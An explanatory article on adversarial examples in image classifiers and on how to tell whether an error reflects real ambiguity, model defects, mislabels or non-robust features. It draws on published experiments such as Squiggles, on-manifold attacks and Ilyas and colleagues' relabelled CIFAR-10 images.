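# Adversarial inputs and natural hard cases: how to tell whether a classifier's error reflects real ambiguity

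## Adversarial inputs, ambiguous inputs and other sources of error

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might sort photographs by the kind of animal they show, handwritten digits by their value, or computer files by their format. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, a very large set of internal numbers, until its answers match the labels people have given to a set of examples, so nobody has to write the rules by hand.

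Classifiers are often very accurate but occasionally make baffling errors. A network that correctly labels a photograph of a school bus may label it an ostrich after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Other errors occur without interference, as when a file-type detector misreads an ordinary script. In both cases, a person would give the right label at once. Before trying to fix such an error, it helps to know whether the model is at fault or the input was harder than it looked, because further work on the model is wasted if the input really fits two classes.

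### Where an input comes from and why a model fails on it

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered or built so that a classifier gets it wrong. A natural hard case is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though nobody altered it to cause an error. Both terms describe how the input arose, not why the classifier got it wrong, though people often confuse these two questions.

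Security researchers have good reason to sort failures by whether an attacker caused them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's vocabulary for the field, covers attacks and leaves out failures that occur without an attacker, such as plain inaccuracy. But the same weakness can produce both kinds of failure. A network that treats green grass as evidence of sheep may report sheep in an unaltered photograph of an empty meadow, and an attacker can exploit this by adding grass to a picture. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected unmodified photographs that one type of network got wrong and found that other networks failed on most of them too. Those photographs are natural hard cases because the researchers selected them without altering them.

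Researchers also disagree about what makes an answer to an altered input a mistake. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) define an adversarial example as an input that does not occur naturally and on which the classifier disagrees with prevailing human judgement. Under that definition people cannot be wrong. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reject it in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* because they wanted to know whether such inputs also fool people. They say the attacker aims to cause a mistake, which they define as a departure from the true label (the class an input really belongs to). The true label may differ from what people say and from the label recorded in a dataset.

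An altered photograph no longer shows a real scene, so its true class is unclear. Elsayed and colleagues assume that a small enough change doesn't affect the class, and they score answers against the label people gave the original. That assumption seems safe for changes nobody can see, but it becomes less safe as the changes get larger.

### Features, boundaries and small changes

A feature is any measurable property of an input that a model uses to choose a class, such as the shape of an ear, the share of green in the picture, or a faint pattern across thousands of pixels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a function that turns an input into a score for each class, and counts it as useful if the scores tend to match the correct labels across the data. By this definition, a feature can be useful even if a person couldn't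 notice it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses the term non-robust for features that predict the class in ordinary data but that a very small change to the input can reverse.

Each possible image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. A decision boundary is the border between two classes in that space. The model has one boundary and the true labels define another, and the model misclassifies the points that fall between them. A successful attack moves an image across the model's boundary without moving it across the true one.

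Perturbation size, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make under a stated measure of distance. One common measure limits the change to any single pixel value, another limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and a third limits how many pixels differ. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 under the first measure lets every pixel value change by up to 8.

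The usual attack works on the loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is far from the correct label. The attacker calculates which way to nudge each pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step, and repeats, pulling the image back whenever the total change exceeds ε. Adversarial training turns this attack into a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal as

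min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and S the set of allowed changes δ. The inner part finds the allowed change to each example that increases the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss on these altered examples. Because y stays fixed while x changes, the method assumes that no change within S alters the true class. If ε is too large, the method trains the model on wrong labels.

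A network trained in this way is a robust model, and one trained only for accuracy on ordinary data is a standard model. Crawford and colleagues trained both kinds on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The standard model classified 94.1% of untouched test images correctly, but only 0.7% after an attack with ε = 8/255. The robust model got 87.8% of the untouched images right and 61.6% after the attack. So adversarial training helps a lot against attacks, but it lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat and still leaves many errors.

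Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the phrase "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that a fair share of the images that fooled one network also fooled networks with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on entirely separate examples. This tendency, called transfer, suggests a cause outside any single network, probably in the data, though many adversarial inputs do not transfer.

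### Ambiguity as a probability

An input is ambiguous if its available content fits more than one class, so no classifier could always label it correctly. The precise definition uses P(y|x), the probability that the true class is y given the input x.

Take a smudged digit. Suppose that whenever a digit looks exactly like this, the writer meant a 4 in 60% of cases and a 9 in 40%. A classifier that always answers 4 is wrong 40% of the time, and one that always answers 9 is wrong 60% of the time. Mixing the answers in the same 60:40 proportion doesn't help: the error is then 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. The best policy is to give the most probable class every time and accept the 40%. In general, the lowest error that any classifier could reach on an input x is

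1 − max P(y|x)

where the maximum runs over the classes y. The average of this quantity over all inputs is the Bayes error, which *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes as the minimum inevitable error of any classifier. If smudges like this one make up 5% of the inputs and every other input has only one possible class, the Bayes error is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. A model that errs on 5% of inputs then has three percentage points that ambiguity cannot explain. As *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) puts it, the quantity helps to separate a deficiency of the current model from the inherent difficulty of the task.

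Ambiguity in an input explains only some errors. If a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9 and the writer meant 9, a model that answers 4 has given the best available answer and is wrong only by chance. If it answers 7, the ambiguity doesn't explain the error. An input near the model's decision boundary isn't necessarily ambiguous, since the boundary may be in the wrong place.

P(y|x) also depends on what x contains. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, two classes overlap when plotted along one measurement, so inputs in the middle are ambiguous. Adding a second measurement may separate the classes completely, even though the objects are the same. Calling a digit or a photograph ambiguous therefore makes little sense without saying what information the classifier had.

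P(y|x) can't be observed in real data, so one substitute is to ask many people to label each input and treat the split of their votes as the probability. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, show that this estimate can be wrong. CIFAR-10's labels in effect date from before its makers shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the roughly 50 votes per test image in CIFAR-10H come from people who saw only the shrunken versions. The minimum error calculated from those votes was higher than the error an existing network had achieved. No classifier can have a lower error than the true minimum, so the votes must have overstated the ambiguity of the task.

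A model's own stated probabilities are no more reliable, because they can match the observed frequencies and still be far from P(y|x) on individual inputs. For example, a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be right about the overall frequency, but the forecasts won't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

### Five explanations of an error

An error can come from real ambiguity, where the content fits several classes and the model gave one that turned out to be wrong. There are at least four other explanations.

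The model may have relied on a predictive feature that people don't notice, or that they notice and rightly ignore. *When more precision is worse* (2026) mentions classifiers that fail to recognise cows on a beach and classifiers that report sheep in pictures of empty grass. If most sheep in the training photographs stood on grass, the model learned a real pattern in those photographs that doesn't help it tell what a sheep is. Non-robust features are another example, though people can't see them even when they look.

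Or the person may have had information that the model lacked. Someone who reads a smudged digit on an envelope can also see the rest of the address, while the classifier may get only the cropped digit. The input is then ambiguous for the model but clear to the person. This differs from ambiguity that nobody could resolve, because giving the model the missing information would remove the ambiguity.

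Sometimes the model is right and the recorded label is wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard test for image classifiers, and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and a third of the images fit several labels. A photograph of a desk can show a computer mouse, a keyboard and a telephone, but its single recorded label often reflects the search term that retrieved it. If that label is "mouse", a model that answers "keyboard" is marked wrong, even though every object in the image is easy to recognise.

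Finally, the error may come from a model-specific defect, a quirk of one trained model rather than a pattern in the data. Crawford and colleagues call adversarial inputs that exploit such defects "adversarial bugs" and describe them as blind spots of a particular set of trained parameters.

The table lists the expected observations under each explanation. "Retraining" means training the model again, either on the same data from a different random start or on changed data. "Small random edits" are slight shifts, crops or colour changes made without regard to the model.

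| Explanation | People | Separately trained models | Retraining | Small random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ambiguity | Disagree when they have the same content | Cannot beat the minimum error on such inputs | More data cannot push the error below the minimum | Answer may switch between the classes that fit |
| Predictive feature people do not notice | Agree with one another, not with the model | Often make the same error | Same data: error returns. Data without the pattern: error goes | Error usually survives |
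| Information the model lacks | Agree with the extra information, disagree or err without it | Share the difficulty if they get the same input | Helps only if the input now includes the information | No clear expectation |
| Wrong recorded label | Careful people side with the model | Often give the same "wrong" answer | No help; correcting the label removes the error | Answer usually stays the same |
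| Model-specific defect | Agree with one another, not with the model | Mostly answer correctly | A new run on the same data usually removes the error | Correct answer often returns |

Each of these predictions needs testing in the case at hand, though some already have support. When Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes to ordinary adversarial images, about 95% kept their wrong label. Under the same changes, about 86% of images built specifically not to transfer returned to the correct label. The network's training had included the same kinds of random edits, so the contrast may be weaker elsewhere. Crawford and colleagues also expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds of weakness, so a single error could be partly a defect and partly a learned pattern.

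No single column of the table is enough to identify the source of an error. Agreement among models is the easiest evidence to over-interpret. An image that every classifier gets wrong may be mislabeled rather than hard or ambiguous. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that 61% of the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got "wrong" had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images. Models of similar design might also share a design fault, which would transfer between them without being a pattern in the data.

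The effects of small edits also need careful interpretation, because a deliberately chosen edit tests something different from a random one. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes confident errors on unmodified images that a small, deliberately chosen change corrects. It suggests that these images also contain valid features of the correct class, which determine the prediction once the change disrupts the misleading features. An error that a chosen edit easily corrects is therefore not necessarily a model-specific defect.

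### Why "it looks easy to me" does not settle the matter

An observer's confidence about an input is some evidence against real ambiguity. It is much less useful for choosing among the other four explanations, because all of them are compatible with an input that looks easy.

An onlooker's confidence about the right label is weaker evidence against ambiguity than it seems. The onlooker has often seen more than the model, such as the full-size photograph, the file name, or the original picture before anyone altered it. A person can also be confident and wrong. One ImageNet photograph is labelled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, a different snake that looks almost identical to anyone but an expert. Volkov and colleagues confirmed this only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

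People's judgments of an image can also vary with viewing conditions. Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered images for about 63 milliseconds each and found that changes designed to fool networks also shifted people's choices. People normally have much longer to look, so this doesn't show that they would make the same errors if they had time to study the picture. But a claim that people find an image easy is incomplete without the conditions under which they viewed it.

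An input can also be hard for people without being ambiguous. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of prime numbers. Most people would guess badly in a hurry, but every whole number is either prime or not. In a task like that, a calculation determines the true label, regardless of how hard people find it.

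## Drawn curves whose true label can be computed

A computer program can determine whether a drawn curve crosses itself. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used such a program to supply the true labels for Squiggles, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of curves. A neural network has to classify each picture by whether its curve crosses itself. The program can also relabel a curve after any change to its shape, which no program can do for a photograph of a dog. This let Kindermans and Staats estimate how close each misclassified curve was to belonging to the other class.

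### From random numbers to a labelled picture

Each picture starts as a list of random numbers, its latent code. Most of the experiments use a family of curves named SineNet, whose codes contain 1,200 numbers describing 300 waves. Added together, the waves give the position of an imaginary pen at time t:

(x, y) = Σ (aᵢ, bᵢ) · sin(ωᵢt + φᵢ), summed over i = 1 to 300

For wave i, aᵢ and bᵢ set how far the wave moves the pen horizontally and vertically, ωᵢ sets its frequency, and φᵢ sets where in its cycle it starts. The program computes the pen's position at 100 evenly spaced times. A second family, Taylor, uses polynomials instead of waves. It needs only 14 numbers and produces less curvy lines.

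The label and the picture both come from those 100 points, but the network gets only the picture. For the label, a geometry library joins the points in order with straight lines and checks whether any of the lines cross. For the picture, the program scales and centres the points in a 60-by-60-pixel square. It then gives each pixel a brightness of about exp(−d²), where d is the distance, in pixel widths, to the nearest point. Brightness is 1 on the curve, 0.37 one pixel away and 0.02 two pixels away.

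Kindermans and Staats could therefore slightly change a curve's latent code, redraw the curve and run the crossing check again, rather than make the usual assumption that a small change leaves the true class the same. The one small flaw is that the check uses points joined by straight lines, which can have more or fewer crossings than the smooth curve. Kindermans and Staats accepted this because they expected such curves to be hard to classify anyway.

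The crossing check works only for pictures that the generator can draw. These pictures form the data manifold, a thin surface within the space of all possible pictures. Inputs on this surface are called on-manifold, and all others are off-manifold. The surface is thin because 100 points have only 200 coordinates, so the pictures can vary in at most 200 independent ways, while 3,600 pixels can vary in 3,600. Almost any direct change to the pixels moves a picture off the manifold, leaving no curve to check. Kindermans and Staats therefore had to assume that these altered pictures keep their original labels, as researchers do with photographs.

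### Distance to the true boundary as a measure of difficulty

At the true decision boundary, a curve only just touches itself. Close to the boundary, a slight change of shape adds or removes a crossing, and the pictures before and after look almost the same. Kindermans and Staats measured difficulty by the distance from a latent code to this boundary, which doesn't depend on the classifier under study.

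Kindermans and Staats couldn't calculate the distance exactly. The crossing check returns only yes or no, which doesn't show which of the 1,200 numbers to change. The search therefore uses a neural network, which does provide that information, to apply the usual stepwise attack to the latent code. It takes 100 steps within a limit ε and then reruns the crossing check. They ran the search with nine limits, doubling from 0.01875 to 4.8, and recorded the smallest one at which the true label changed.

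The recorded value is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Suppose the search changes the label with a limit of 0.075 but not with 0.0375. Some change of at most 0.075 is then enough, but a search in a better direction might have found one of 0.02. Any change the search counts as a success does change the label, because the crossing check determines whether the label changed.

When a network misclassifies a curve, the search directions computed from that network are suspect for the same reason as its answer. So to study errors on SineNet curves, Kindermans and Staats guided the search with a separate network trained on Taylor curves. It classified 97.59% of SineNet curves correctly, so its directions should usually be good. Because the two networks have the same design, they may still make some of the same mistakes. For curves that both get wrong, the search would overestimate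 the distance to the boundary. That bias would work against the main finding about ordinary errors, which is that many of them are very close to the boundary.

### Errors on unaltered curves

Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a common image classifier, on 66,355,200 SineNet pictures without repeating any, about 55 times as many as ImageNet's training set contains. The network classified 98.75% of 98,304 new pictures correctly, leaving roughly 1,200 errors. The same network reached only 89.35% with about 33,000 training pictures and 97.95% with about 2 million. More examples removed most of the errors in the small-data version, so those errors were not due to ambiguity.

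Of the errors that remained after training on 66 million pictures, 53% were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, the smallest distance tested. Only 6% of all samples were that close. A change of 0.01875, spread evenly over the latent code, alters each number by about 0.0005, whereas the numbers that set the waves' strength and frequency are typically around 1 in size.

These percentages imply that the network misclassified about 11% of the curves in the closest band and about 0.6% of the rest. Errors were nearly 18 times as likely in the closest band, which is strong evidence that closeness to the boundary is relevant to them. But because the network still classified about 89% of the closest curves correctly, many pictures near the boundary must contain enough information to determine the label. "Near-ambiguous" is therefore a fairer description of the errors there than "ambiguous".

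Kindermans and Staats also raised the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels, which increased accuracy to 99.59% and eliminated about two-thirds of the errors. The crossing check never used the pixels, so the task stayed the same and only the network's input became more detailed. This suggests that many of the original errors occurred because the pictures lacked detail that the program had. But the network also does more computation on larger pictures, so the extra detail may not account for the whole gain.

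### Changing the curve and changing the pixels

Kindermans and Staats next attacked the network by changing the latent codes, so that every altered picture remained one the generator could draw. They scored the network's answers against the recomputed labels. Of the nine limits they tried on the size of the change, 0.075 lowered accuracy the most, to 94.8%. Larger changes lowered it less. They often changed the true label along with the network's answer, and they could move a curve so far that it became easier to classify. The curves misclassified under this attack were closer to the true boundary than typical curves, but not as close as those in ordinary errors.

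Changing the pixels directly reduced accuracy far more, to 12.86% at ε = 0.15, where ε is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures. Spread evenly, a change of that size alters each pixel by 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one of the 255 steps in a standard greyscale image. The curves the attack affected were no closer to the true boundary than curves in general, and a curve with a big, obvious loop was about as vulnerable as a marginal one, so ambiguity can't explain errors like these.

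The two values of ε, 0.075 in the latent code and 0.15 in the pixels, have different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The comparison is still informative because the latent limits covered a 256-fold range and none of them reduced accuracy below 94.8%. The on-manifold attack still roughly quadrupled the error rate, from 1.25% to 5.2%, and a better search might have raised it further.

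Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, had already run a similar experiment with letters. Their generator drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. For each letter that a pixel attack had altered, they searched for the most similar picture the generator could draw. This was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved the picture at nearly a right angle to the manifold of pictures the generator could draw.

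Stutz and colleagues also defined an on-manifold adversarial example more strictly than most later work does. The network must misclassify the altered picture, and the original class must still be the most probable one for it. When they increased the number of training pictures from 250 to 40,000, ordinary errors and successful on-manifold attacks fell together, while pixel attacks on normally trained networks succeeded about as often as before. They concluded that on-manifold errors are ordinary errors that a search has found. But they treated each letter as a separate manifold, which leaves out the border between letters. Kindermans and Staats could include the border in Squiggles, so they could measure each error's distance from it.

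### Why leaving the manifold is an easy way to cause errors

Stutz and colleagues give one mathematical reason for the right angle in their appendix. A well-trained network has a loss close to zero at every point of the manifold near a typical example, so moving along the manifold barely changes the loss. The direction that raises the loss fastest must therefore point away from the manifold, and an attacker who follows that direction will leave it.

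Training also does little to control how a network behaves off the manifold. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proved this for small networks whose training data lie on a flat surface. Training never adjusts the part of the first layer's weights that points away from the surface, so that part keeps its random starting values. These values don't affect the network's output on the training data, but they allow a small change away from the surface to flip the answer. Starting with smaller random values, or penalising large weights during training, made the networks less vulnerable.

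In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) dispute that leftover starting values are the main cause. In their model of the data, groups of examples also differ by small random shifts away from the surface, and a fully trained network learns these shifts. They agree about the geometry, though, and proved that, under their assumptions, the more the number of pixels exceeds the number of ways the data vary, the smaller the change needed to fool a two-layer network. Extra resolution that adds no useful detail should therefore make a classifier easier to attack.

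The high-resolution Squiggles partly fit this prediction. Going from 60 by 60 to 120 by 120 pixels quadrupled the number of pixels, but the curves still came from 100 points. Without noise in training, the network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. On-manifold attacks became even rarer, and the most effective one reduced accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%. The extra pixels added useful detail, which may be why vulnerability fell along the manifold despite rising off it.

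These results also explain why distance to a network's own boundary is a poor measure of ambiguity. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured that distance, again as an upper bound, for 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs and found the boundary close by in dozens of directions at right angles to one another. If a standard network's boundary is that close to photographs it classifies correctly, closeness to it can't be used to separate ambiguous photographs from clear ones. Distance to the true boundary could be used instead, but computing it requires something like the crossing check.

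### Training with pixel noise

If pixel attacks succeed because they leave the manifold, adding off-manifold pictures to the training data should stop most of them. Kindermans and Staats tested this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training. Accuracy under the ε = 0.15 attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, so about 92% fewer attacks succeeded. The remaining errors were about as close to the true boundary as ordinary errors, and they looked similarly difficult to Kindermans and Staats.

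The noise moves a 60 by 60 picture a total distance of about 4.8, far more than the attack does, but spreads that movement over 3,600 directions. In any given direction, it moves about 3% of pictures by 0.15 or more. Millions of training pictures therefore include many that the noise has moved at least as far as the attack would, in whichever direction the attacker might choose.

Kindermans and Staats describe this as inflating the manifold, but another account predicts the same result without mentioning manifolds. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. If it misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, the distance to its boundary is

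−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.08 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is about 0.19, slightly more than the 0.15 the attacker may use. So any training that makes a network this accurate in noise should defeat most attacks of that size. Ford and colleagues found that real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to the formula, even though their boundaries aren't flat.

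The noise experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the off-manifold explanation than the attack on the latent codes. It fits the explanation, but the result would probably have been the same if noise training simply moved the network's boundary further from every picture. Kindermans and Staats also report a result that complicates their account. After noise training, the attacks concentrated on meaningful parts of the curve, which makes them look like changes to its shape. But when Kindermans and Staats split each attack into a part along the original manifold and a part away from it, most of the effect came from the part away from it.

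Noise training also works less well on larger pictures. At 120 by 120 pixels, an attacker needs ε = 0.30 to change each pixel as much as ε = 0.15 does at 60 by 60. Under these attacks, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 88.52% on the larger pictures and 92.84% on the smaller ones. Kindermans and Staats don't expect the defence to scale indefinitely, and note that it had worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

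### On-manifold errors that are not ambiguous

Not every on-manifold error is excusable, although the Squiggles results might suggest so. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) classify points on two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The spheres never touch, so no data point is ambiguous. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a search confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Kindermans and Staats fairly object that such points aren't pictures, so it makes no sense to ask whether a person would notice the change, but the points' true labels are still unambiguous.

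Rendered objects are a closer test, because people can recognise them. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) produced about 500,000 images of 3D models from 11 categories, choosing the camera position and lighting at random from known ranges. Starting from images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, they searched for nearby camera settings that made it fail. They found such settings for 71% of the images, changing the camera settings by an average of 1.83% of their range. Changing only the lights caused errors on 42%. The network's ordinary errors were spread over all kinds of views, with no sign that odd angles caused them.

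This is compatible with the 94.8% accuracy on Squiggles because the two networks differed greatly in training data and error rate. Madan's ResNet-18 classified only about 75% of new images correctly, even when they showed familiar objects under conditions drawn from the same ranges as in training. When a quarter of random views produce an error, most correct views will probably have an error nearby. The Squiggles network had over 100 times as much training data and an error rate of 1.25%. Together, the results suggest that on-manifold errors are common at ordinary levels of accuracy and become rare only with huge amounts of clean data.

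A simpler experiment by Madan and colleagues supports this reading. They trained networks to separate two boxes of random points with a clear gap between them. Networks needed almost 100 times as much training data to begin resisting on-manifold attacks in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions 10 million points weren't enough. Even with enough data, resistance could depend on a network's random starting weights. When the researchers retrained one resistant network on freshly drawn data, the attack succeeded in only 8% of cases, but when they changed its starting weights, it succeeded in 99%.

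The errors in that experiment were near the edge of a class, although no point in either box was ambiguous. So an error's closeness to the true boundary doesn't prove ambiguity by itself. Closeness is stronger evidence of ambiguity in Squiggles, because two curves on opposite sides of the boundary can produce almost identical pictures.

The search method also matters. Madan and colleagues used one that doesn't follow the loss. They report that earlier work on the two boxes, which followed the loss as the Squiggles attack does, could find on-manifold errors only when the data had more than about 60 dimensions. SineNet's codes have 1,200 dimensions, so the Squiggles attack may not have this problem, but the possibility that it missed errors is a reason to treat 94.8% as the best case for the network.

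### From curves to photographs

No program can generate every photograph a camera might take, so researchers studying on-manifold attacks on photographs have to approximate the manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tried two approximations and got results that seem to conflict with Squiggles. In one test on CIFAR-10, attacks confined to the 500 directions in which the training photographs vary most reduced a standard network's accuracy to 12%. Attacks of the same size in the 500 directions of least variation reduced it to 22%.

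In the other test, Xiao and colleagues changed the latent codes of a learned image generator. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.41%, compared with 5.39% for an ordinary pixel attack. On handwritten digits the pixel attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 3.92%, compared with 10.74% for the latent-code attack. They could not recompute the true label, so they tried to preserve it by using generators that take the class label as an input. In Squiggles, large changes to the latent code often altered the true label, and scoring against the old label would have counted many correct answers as errors. A learned generator can also draw pictures that no camera would produce. These results show that approximate on-manifold attacks can be powerful, but not how many of the resulting errors are near a true boundary.

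Other work on photographs agrees better with Squiggles. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), attacks that had to leave an approximate manifold needed much smaller changes to CIFAR-10 photographs than attacks that had to stay on it. The on-manifold changes were also visually meaningful; one turned a plane into a bird. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar pattern inside models that match pictures with text, where attacked photographs moved in directions in which ordinary photographs rarely vary. However, that evidence concerns a model's internal representation of the photographs, not the photographs themselves.

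*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) avoids the approximation by changing the data. It replaces ImageNet photographs with the nearest pictures that a learned generator can produce, so the manifold is known exactly. Training on on-manifold attacks improved both ordinary accuracy and resistance to those attacks, but pixel attacks still broke the network, much as Stutz and colleagues had found with letters. Image generators have improved since then, and *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) directly searches the latent codes of a pretrained one. But even a perfect image generator has no equivalent of the crossing check, so an attacker can't use it to determine when a changed dog has stopped being a dog.

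Detecting AI-generated images is unusual in that the label is certain, since anything the generator draws is AI-generated. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) altered the random starting point from which a generator draws its picture until a detector failed, then trained a detector on the resulting images. This improved performance on unfamiliar images substantially more than training on pixel attacks did.

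Applying the Squiggles results to ordinary photographs means extrapolating from one task and one network design. Kindermans and Staats also didn't measure human judgements. They displayed samples of 25 misclassified curves and described them as hard or easy to read, which is a reasonable first look but not an experiment. They also found a few errors far from the true boundary that neither noise training nor staying on the manifold had removed. Some of these might come from non-robust features, which the experiment wasn't designed to isolate.

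## CIFAR-10 images relabelled to match their perturbations

No program can recompute the true label of an altered photograph, so researchers needed another way to find out what an attack changes. Ilyas and colleagues used an attack on one network to alter CIFAR-10 images, relabelled the images to match the alterations, and trained a second network on them. When tested on ordinary photographs, the second network had learned a good deal about real animals and vehicles, which it should not have done if the alterations only exploited quirks of the first network.

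### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues started with a standard network trained on CIFAR-10. For each training photograph, they chose a target class and ran the stepwise attack for 100 steps to move the photograph towards that class. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the altered image could be at most a straight-line distance of 0.5 from the original. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, a change of that size alters each by about 0.009, or a little over 2 on the usual 0–255 scale. The team then labelled each altered image with its target class, so a photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a frog went into the new training set as "frog". To a person, almost every label in the set would look wrong.

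A new network trained from scratch on the relabelled images alone classified 63.3% of normal photographs correctly when the target classes were chosen at random. With fixed targets, where every class received the label of the next class in the list, it got 43.7% right. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% for random targets, 64.4% for fixed targets and 96.6% for ordinary training.

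The fixed version is the harder test. Every dog in it is labelled "frog" and every frog is labelled "horse". The visible content predicts these labels perfectly, but a network that relied on it would call a real frog a horse. Only the perturbation connects the images labelled "frog" with real frogs. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the same network against test labels shifted by one place, its accuracy was only 16.2%. So it relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content.

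The test gave the opposite result in a control, where Ilyas and colleagues repeated the construction with attacks on a robust network, one whose answers rarely change under small perturbations. These perturbations should contain little information about the target class. When each class had a fixed new label, the new network classified 5.8% of normal photographs correctly and gave the shifted label for 65.5%, as expected of a network that had learned the visible content.

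The random version of the same control gave 25.2%, well above guessing. An attack can slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, which helps when the labels are otherwise random. This leakage may account for part of the 63.3%, although Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found the effect small. Leakage is much less of a problem with fixed labels, because the visible content as a whole points to the wrong class. The lower figure, 43.7%, is therefore the better evidence that the perturbations contain predictive information people don't notice.

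Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though its size depends on the set-up. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, got 46.8% and 21.9%. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, ran only the fixed version and got 33.2% when limiting the straight-line distance and 23.7% when limiting the change to each pixel value. In that last run, the network did better on the shifted labels, at 40.4%, so it had relied more on the visible content. All these results are above the 10% expected from guessing.

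### Useful features and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f turns an input x into a number, scaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. It is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature points to the correct class and negative when it points to the other one. A feature is robustly useful if it still points to the correct class on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input:

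E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

As in adversarial training, S is the set of allowed changes. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but doesn't meet the second for any γ ≥ 0. Because the second condition depends on S, a feature may be robust to small perturbations but not to larger ones.

Ordinary training, like these definitions, does not depend on what people can see, so it does not favour the shape of an ear over a faint pattern that predicts the class equally well.

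### A worked example with 10,000 weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a tiny change can reverse a very reliable prediction. Suppose each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and consists of 10,000 independent measurements drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1. The sign of a single measurement matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

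The sum of all 10,000, however, has a mean of 300y and a standard deviation of only 100, because the random variations partly cancel. Its sign is wrong only when the sum is more than three standard deviations from the mean in the wrong direction, so it gives the correct class about 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.06 against the label. The shift is small compared with the standard deviation of 1, so no single measurement looks unusual. But it moves the mean of each measurement from 0.03y to −0.03y and the mean of the sum from 300y to −300y, so accuracy falls from about 99.9% to about 0.1%.

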